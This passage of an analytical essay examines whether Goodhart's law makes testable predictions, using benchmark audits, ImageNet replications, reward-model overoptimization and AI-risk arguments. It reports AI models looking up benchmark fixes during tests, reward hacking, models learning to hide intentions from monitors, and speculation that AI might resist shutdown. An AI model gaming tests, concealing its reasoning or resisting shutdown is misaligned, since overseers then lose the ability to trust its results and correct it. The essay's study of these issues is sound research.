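METR lists what would make a low rate of reward hacking believable. It says a developer should not train against the model's written reasoning, because that would teach the model to conceal its intentions. The developer should also monitor its own use of the model extensively and share the incidents it finds with outsiders. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle the question, because testers would need deep access to the company's systems. With that access, they could plant known examples of cheating and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught nearly all of them and the hacking rate still fell, there would be much less reason to suspect that the model was hiding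 its hacking.

### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI models write software. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and gave up on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

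OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI had picked problems that models find hard, but it implies that at least 82 of the 500 are faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

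The second problem OpenAI found raised scores instead of lowering them. OpenAI used one model to question three others, including one each from Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, which they had evidently seen during training. OpenAI also noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. The company concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement. That conclusion goes further than the audit, which shows that answers had leaked but not how much the leak raised scores.

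OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with researchers making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. A model that passed all the sound tasks and no broken ones would have scored 73% by the first count or 66% by the second, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of tasks.

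Models had also found answers that were available during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Hyrax (2026) reports more of Cursor's results, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% under the strict set-up. The score would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks where it looked up the fix. It apparently could have solved most of them itself, so the hacking rate overstates how much the score was inflated.

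### Which of these failures belong to Goodhart's law?

People often count all of these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, which would protect the law from counterexamples as effectively as explaining away every success. SWE-bench scores were too low where the tests were too strict, and too high where the tests were lax or the answers had leaked. If errors in both directions confirm the law, and so do errors unrelated to anyone's incentives, then every imperfect benchmark confirms it.

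A fair way to sort these failures is to ask whether the measure would have failed even if nobody had gained anything by scoring well. The faulty tests would have, because engineers wrote them to check one particular change to a program, and they were just as faulty on the day the benchmark came out. Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain them, any more than it is needed to explain a thermometer that leaves the factory reading two degrees too high.

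The faults mattered more as scores rose, which resembles the extremal mechanism. When the best model passes a quarter of the tasks, a few impossible tasks hardly affect the comparison between models, but when the leaders pass four-fifths, much of the remaining difference may come from faults. But a model that didn't cheat, and whose developers had never heard of the benchmark, would reach the same ceiling, so optimizing for the score isn't the cause.

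Leaked answers are harder to classify because they can leak in several ways. SWE-bench's problems come from public projects that companies use as training data, so models would have seen many of the fixes by accident even if the benchmark had never existed. People also discuss a famous benchmark and copy its problems and solutions around the internet, in which case its popularity as a target contributed to the leak. If a company deliberately trained on the test problems to get a better score, that would be as clear a case of Goodhart's law as teaching to the test. OpenAI's audit doesn't distinguish these causes. Researchers could separate the first from the others by comparing how well models remember fixes in the benchmark and similar fixes from the same projects that were left out. If models remember both equally well, the benchmark's status as a target made no difference.

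Looking up answers during the test is a stronger example of Goodhart's law if training for scores made models more likely to do it. Cursor's finding that newer models do it more is consistent with this, but newer models are also more capable, which could explain the increase.

### Image classifiers after a decade of competition

Goodhart's law could plausibly have held for ImageNet, an older benchmark consisting of many labelled photographs. Researchers competed for nearly ten years to classify its images, repeatedly adjusting their programs against the same test images. Many people expected that the programs had adapted to those particular images and that much of the later progress was illusory.

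In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet models on 10,000 new photographs, collected from the same source as the originals and labelled under similar instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

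If competition had caused the fall, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because researchers had had longer to adapt them to the old images. They lost less. On ImageNet the relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that scored 60% on the old images would get about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would get about 69%. Each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 it was worth about 1.7 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

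Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. They built two other versions of the new ImageNet test, using photographs that a larger share of labellers had matched to the category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. But they can't exclude a form of adaptation that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

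ImageNet scores overstated models' accuracy on new photographs, but they remained a very good guide to which model was better, and choosing models by score kept improving accuracy on new photographs. That refutes only the claim that every measure fails once it becomes a target. A defender of the law who replies that ten years of competition was too little pressure has to say how many years would be enough.

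The offsetting-forces reply is more interesting here, because Recht and colleagues suggest what the forces might be. Competitors may learn so little each time they use the test that repeated use does little damage, or the programs people build may be too similar to exploit its quirks. Their data favour neither explanation, but both could be tested on other benchmarks.

### Fresh questions for language models

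Researchers have since repeated the exercise for language models, with less uniform results. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on a newly written set of the same kind. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and those more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to drop more. The leading models' scores dropped little or not at all.

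Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated the writing of new questions by having a language model turn each problem into a short program that changes the numbers and names, keeps the calculation the same and works out the new answer. They tested 16 models on four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME, an American school competition, and Beyond-AIME, a set of problems at least as hard but much less widely used.

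| Benchmark | Average score, original questions | Average score, new versions | Change in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 0.81 |

All 16 models scored lower on the new versions of both AIME exams. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the original questions. The rewriting can't explain the drop, because the same procedure barely changed scores on the other two benchmarks, and scores fell twice as much on the 2024 exam, which had circulated longer, as on the 2025 one. The GSM8K problems are even more familiar, but they are easy enough for the models that familiarity makes no difference.

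The ranking changed more than it did on ImageNet. GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place on AIME 2024 to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Someone choosing between models by their AIME 2024 scores would usually have chosen well but occasionally made a serious mistake.

These results are closer to what the law's defenders expect, but they measure how long the questions had been public, not how much anyone gained from a high score. To test their explanation more sharply, Cheng and colleagues propose rewriting two sets of problems, one released before the models' training data ends and one released after. If familiarity explains the results, scores should fall only on the older set. If scores fell equally on both, the new versions would just be harder, as Recht and colleagues think their new photographs were.

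## What a testable version would have to predict

Cheng and colleagues named a result that would count against their own explanation. People who apply Goodhart's law to a new target rarely name one, although the theorems, experiments and field studies provide most of what they would need to do so.

### What to fix before the result is known

A defender who wants the law to be testable has to write down five things before anyone knows how the target turned out:

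1. Which quantity is the proxy, and what shows that it differs from the goal.
2. How to measure optimization pressure, and how much of it the target will apply.
3. An independent measure of the goal.
4. What should happen to the goal, and to the gap between goal and proxy, as pressure rises.
5. The conditions under which the target should work.

Fixing these in advance leaves little room for the replies people gave about smallpox. The first item needs evidence that the proxy ranks some options wrongly, preferably from a setting other than the one being forecast, as Meehl proposed for reinforcers. Evidence of a constant error isn't enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that using a proxy with a constant error to choose from more and more answers won't systematically lower their true quality.

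The test also has to select on the proxy as strongly as its eventual use will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs checking under the selection it will guide. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why. A language model gives a good answer 49% of the time (true quality 0.9, proxy score 0.62), a mediocre one 49% of the time (true quality 0.6, proxy score 0.48), and a bad one that the reward model overrates 2% of the time (true quality 0.4, proxy score 0.64). The bad answer has the highest proxy score, so stronger selection on the proxy makes it more likely to be chosen.

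The correlation between quality and score is about 0.88, so the proxy looks excellent. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers raises average quality from 0.74 to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4. After that, the bad answer turns up so often that average quality falls, dropping below its starting level at n = 19 and reaching 0.47 at n = 100. Tests of the reward model with up to four answers would have shown only improvement.

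A claim can legitimately exclude some cases if it does so from the beginning. Marklund and colleagues, for example, limit theirs to objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieved them. This excludes objectives that judge the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people, so an imitator that works well isn't evidence against their claim.

The stated goal may also turn out to be a poor one. Neth defends people who change their test of machine intelligence whenever an AI system passes it, arguing that a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence and they are replacing a faulty one. That is often reasonable, but the result of the old forecast should still stand, and the new test needs a new forecast.

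### Four forms the prediction could take

Suppose a government is about to pay hospital managers bonuses for short waiting times, and a critic cites Goodhart's law. To make the claim testable, she could predict a failure rate, a comparison, a turning point or a particular mechanism.

| Version | Example | What would refute it | What a planner would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Half of all such schemes will make patients' health worse | A clearly lower share among all schemes of this kind | How worried to be before knowing any details |
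| Comparison | Larger bonuses will produce a larger gap between waiting times and health | No larger gap where hospitals received larger bonuses at random | That pressure matters, but not whether health will suffer |
| Turning point | Health will start to decline once the bonus reaches 10% to 20% of a manager's pay | A decline that starts below 10%, or no decline by 20% | Where to stop |
| Mechanism | Hospitals will delay serious cases to hurry minor ones | No longer waits for serious cases | What to watch, and which safeguard to add |

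A predicted failure rate is easy to refute with enough cases. If half of all such schemes failed, a random sample of 20 would include five or fewer failures only about 2% of the time. But the failure rate for hospital bonuses is a poor guide to the rate for reward models, so an argument about AI would need a separate count.

The comparison is probably the easiest version to defend, because it doesn't include the claim that the target will do harm. A commenter on the online post *nostalgebraist recursive goodhart's law* similarly describes the law as a loss of correlation that needn't become a reversal.

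A version that predicts the range in which the turning point will fall is the most informative and the easiest to get wrong. Such forecasts usually assume that performance on the goal will change direction only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a proof that with best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 1%. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is 31% with one answer, 42% with three, 19% with twenty and 63% with a hundred, so it changes direction twice. With best-of-n, true quality does change direction at most once if quality rises and then falls as the proxy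 score increases. A forecaster who relies on that assumption should state it.

Claims about mechanisms are often the easiest to check. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to add tests. Good programs tend to have tests because careful work produces both, but the agent may write tests that pass without taking any more care over the program. Researchers could randomly give this instruction to half the agents and count the bugs in every program with separate hidden tests. If the instructed agents produced fewer bugs, the prediction would be wrong.

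The same paper's definition of the extremal mechanism is less useful. It covers any case where optimization beyond some threshold makes the outcome worse, so calling a failure extremal adds nothing to saying that it happened. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, one can check beforehand whether the target will push the proxy outside its observed range.

The table leaves out some versions of the law because nobody could refute them. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls overoptimization "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives", roughly meaning objectives that reduce many human wishes to a simpler score. Without a figure for how much optimization pressure causes failure, a system that hasn't failed yet is no evidence against the guarantee.

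### A full prediction for a reward model

A complete forecast for a reward model might look like the following. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

A company trains a reward model on 100,000 comparisons between answers and uses it to choose the best of n answers to each customer's question. The proxy is the reward model's score. Its rankings differed from human graders' rankings on a quarter of 1,000 fresh pairs of answers, so it ranks some answers wrongly. The company measures pressure by the KL divergence and will test values of n up to 10,000, or 8.2 nats. The goal is the average grade from people who don't know how many answers the reward model chose from, and whose grades aren't used in training. On their scale, an answer chosen at random averages 0.

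The company predicts the turning point from earlier results. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the divergence budget in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A budget that grows more slowly misses possible improvement, and one that grows faster risks overoptimization. In two pilots, the company's graders preferred answers chosen at 2.8 nats when the reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons and at 3.7 nats when it was trained on 10,000. Ten times as much data added 0.9 nats, so the company forecasts 4.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons, or about 270 answers. Allowing for error, its range is 4 to 5.5 nats, or about 150 to 660 answers.

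Aouad and colleagues' theory doesn't imply a later fall, so the company takes the curve's shape from Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula and expects a peak grade of 0.60. It also records what two rival theories predict, assuming all three agree at ten answers.

| Answers to choose from | The company's forecast | If the grade levels off | If the only error is independent and follows a bell curve |
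|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak, so searching for the best n directly would mostly measure noise. The company instead predicts how much the average grade will fall between 300 answers and 10,000. The range of turning points implies a fall of 0.03 to 0.11.

The test also needs enough questions to detect the smallest predicted fall. Suppose the difference between the two grades for a question has a standard deviation of 0.8. With 1,000 questions, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.025, nearly as large as that fall. With 4,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.013, and if the grade had levelled off, a measured fall of 0.03 or more would appear by chance only about once in 100 attempts. Using 4,000 questions would take 40 million answers, but people would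 have to grade only the 12,000 that the reward model chose.

The forecast is wrong if the measured fall is smaller than 0.03 or larger than 0.11. It doesn't apply if the company penalizes unfamiliar answers or collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model. If the grade doesn't fall, the company can still predict a fall at a million answers, but that is a new forecast and the old one has failed.

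### The argument that powerful AI will do serious harm

People who worry about AI often cite Goodhart's law because it seems to supply a step in an argument like this one:

1. Developers will train powerful AI systems to maximize a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want.
2. The proxy will rank some outcomes wrongly.
3. Any proxy that ranks some outcomes wrongly damages the goal if a system pushes it far enough.
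4. Powerful AI systems will push it that far.
5. The damage will be serious, and people won't be able to stop it in time.

The argument's conclusion is that powerful AI trained on a proxy will do serious harm. Versions of the argument differ in which steps they spell out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an innocuous-seeming goal can lead an AI agent to dangerous intermediate goals such as self-preservation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a version that assumes humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and examines why sceptics are unconvinced by it.

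The first two premises are well supported, and Goodhart's law supplies the third. The version "some targets fail badly" shows only that powerful AI might do harm, and "targets tend to fail" helps only if somebody has measured the failure rate for systems of this type. "Every target fails" would be strong enough, but one working target refutes it. The argument therefore needs the version in which a proxy fails if pushed far enough, and a fourth premise about how far is enough.

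The third premise is false as it stands, because in some of the theorems, and in most of Karwowski and colleagues' small problems, an imperfect proxy never damages the goal. A defender can replace it with the claim that the proxies developers actually use do damage the goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows why this claim needs its own evidence. It proves that however little a specification lets a proxy differ from human values, some proxy that meets the specification is catastrophic. But it adds that the catastrophic proxy in the proof isn't natural, and that the most natural proxies should be well aligned if the specification is strict. Neth's Actual Balance is a more promising replacement because people can sometimes judge in advance whether it holds.

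Neth gives two reasons why proxy failure is especially relevant to AI. Developers apply a lot of optimization pressure and will probably apply more, and a system used worldwide can do more damage than a single person. The growing pressure supports the fourth premise only if it can reach the turning point. The scale of use supports the fifth, since wider use multiplies the damage without bringing the turning point closer.

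How much optimization it takes to reach the turning point, and then to cause real harm, varies widely. In the illustrative forecast, the grade peaks when the company chooses from about 270 answers, but by the same formula it would have to choose from about 270 million before its customers were worse off than with answers picked at random. At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose accuracy was already falling at the first checkpoints. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

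The logged KL divergence in that run was below 0.01 nats at all three checkpoints, while OpenAI could typically reach 10 nats on tasks such as summarization. The figures may not be comparable, since training logs often average the divergence over each word or part of a word instead of summing it over the whole answer. Even so, a forecaster who used OpenAI's figure for the legal model would have been badly wrong.

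The fifth premise needs the most additional support. Marklund and colleagues point out that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. In one standard example, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then chopped down the whole forest where they were scarce. The failure was serious within the simulation but endangered no one. Marklund and colleagues expect worse from more competent systems, such as an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid.

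People might still notice the damage and stop. But they might notice too late, and Neth points out that an AI system might also resist being switched off and that people might blame the harm on something else. None of this follows from Goodhart's law, so a critic who accepts the law could still reject the conclusion.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, try to support the third, fourth and fifth premises together. They argue that a model never exactly satisfies its training objective, because its capacity and data are limited and its developers stop before finding the best possible version. The objective also omits part of what the developers want. Under strong optimization, they argue, a "plausible default" is that the goal falls as the proxy rises. Because nobody can tell in advance when the goal will start to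 fall, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. To get from a falling goal to a loss of human control, they separately assume that capable agents with many different goals will tend to protect themselves and resist correction.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the effect of strong selection depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy. Maier and colleagues base their case for the default on this tail. They think strong selection harms the goal unless the discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal does. They consider a thinner tail unlikely because the proxy leaves many dimensions of human preference unconstrained, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them.

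Maier and colleagues overstate what the theorems require. With bell curves, a useful proxy keeps raising the average goal even as its correlation with the goal falls, so the falling correlation doesn't show that optimization has become useless, as they take it to. Having many dimensions doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail either, since the sum of a fixed number of independent light-tailed errors is also light-tailed. They could be right if the errors reinforce each other, or if a system exploits the dimension with the worst error. They also acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

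People can grade an answer without being able to write down what they want, and the grades carry information about the tail. This counts against their argument that the tail is unknowable because nobody can express the goal as a formula. The company in the example could calculate what share of the gain in the reward model's score shows up in the human grades at 10, 300 and 10,000 answers. As the number of answers rose, this share would stay the same if the error were independent and followed a bell curve, but it would shrink towards zero if the discrepancy were heavy-tailed and there were a limit to how well an answer could meet the goal.

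Researchers can also estimate a turning point from such grades. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the best amount of selection, without any knowledge of how the language model works. Its main limitation is that it needs true scores, but developers have to collect them only once. So the claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is too strong for systems like these if "in advance" means before a system goes into use. The claim is probably true, but much less alarming, if it means before anyone has measured the goal at all.

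A more worrying reading is that nobody can predict the breaking point of a more capable system from experiments on weaker ones. Researchers could test this on existing models by forecasting each new model's turning point from its smaller predecessors. Suppose they make 20 forecasts, each giving a range that they expect to contain the turning point 80% of the time. If about 16 turning points fall inside their ranges, the claim is false for that class of systems. If only eight do, that is far too few to explain by chance, and Maier and colleagues have strong support.

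Rare exploits are harder to detect. Suppose one answer in a million is bad but gets the reward model's top score. The company's 40 million answers would include about 40 of these, and the reward model would choose nearly all of them, so they would make up about 1% of the answers chosen as the best of 10,000. Replacing 1% of good answers with bad ones would hardly change the average grade, but somebody who read the chosen answers might well notice. Reading the answers would not reveal an exploit that the system learns only through further training, or one that only a more capable system could carry out. Maier and colleagues' claim is strongest for exploits like these, and experiments on current models give the least evidence about them either way.

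They suggest that developers could stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. But if the breaking point can't be located, developers can't know whether the margin is large enough. They could instead set the limit at the highest pressure at which independent graders have confirmed that the goal is still improving. This doesn't require knowing the breaking point, and developers could raise the limit as they tested further.

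### Defending the law without a forecast

Someone who can't supply a forecast can still make a good case for the law as a warning, which may be what most people have in mind when they quote Strathern's sentence. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies recommends using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than to take high-stakes action. A manager can follow this advice without believing her target will fail. For example, a £50,000 audit that would prevent a £5 million failure is worth paying for whenever the chance of that failure is above 1%. The commenter who described the law as a loss of correlation also thinks people can generally work out the range in which a measure is good enough, though perhaps not in theoretical work on AI.

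A defender who treats the law as a warning gives up the third premise of the argument about AI, because a warning to watch out for a disaster isn't a reason to expect one. The warning also applies equally to every target. If an institution has 50 targets and only enough money to audit five, the warning doesn't help it choose which ones. For that, it needs to know something about the stakes, the opportunities for gaming or the tail of the errors.

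Another defence is that testing at the highest pressure may be unsafe. Nobody should let a very capable AI system run an electricity grid just to find out whether it damages its goal. This is a strong reason not to demand a direct test, and it also means that the lack of an observed catastrophe isn't much evidence that one won't happen. But the defender has to rely on extrapolation from weaker systems or from simulations, and should say which extrapolation and how uncertain it is. The same applies to anyone who claims that the system is safe at that pressure, since they haven't tested it either.

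Tests at moderate pressure can still change how confident people should be that a proxy will fail. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that a proxy will fail within the range of pressure its developers plan to use. Suppose also that a test at moderate pressure has a 70% chance of showing the gains levelling off early if the proxy will fail in that range, and a 10% chance if it won't. If the test shows early levelling off, the probability of failure rises from 50% to about 88%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 25%.

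A defender who becomes more confident when the moderate test finds early levelling off has to become less confident when it doesn't, because a test can't support the law if every possible result would count in its favour. He can avoid this only by saying beforehand that the failure he fears would give no early sign, as a one-in-a-million exploit might not. The test would then leave his confidence at 50% whatever it found, and early levelling off wouldn't be evidence for that failure.
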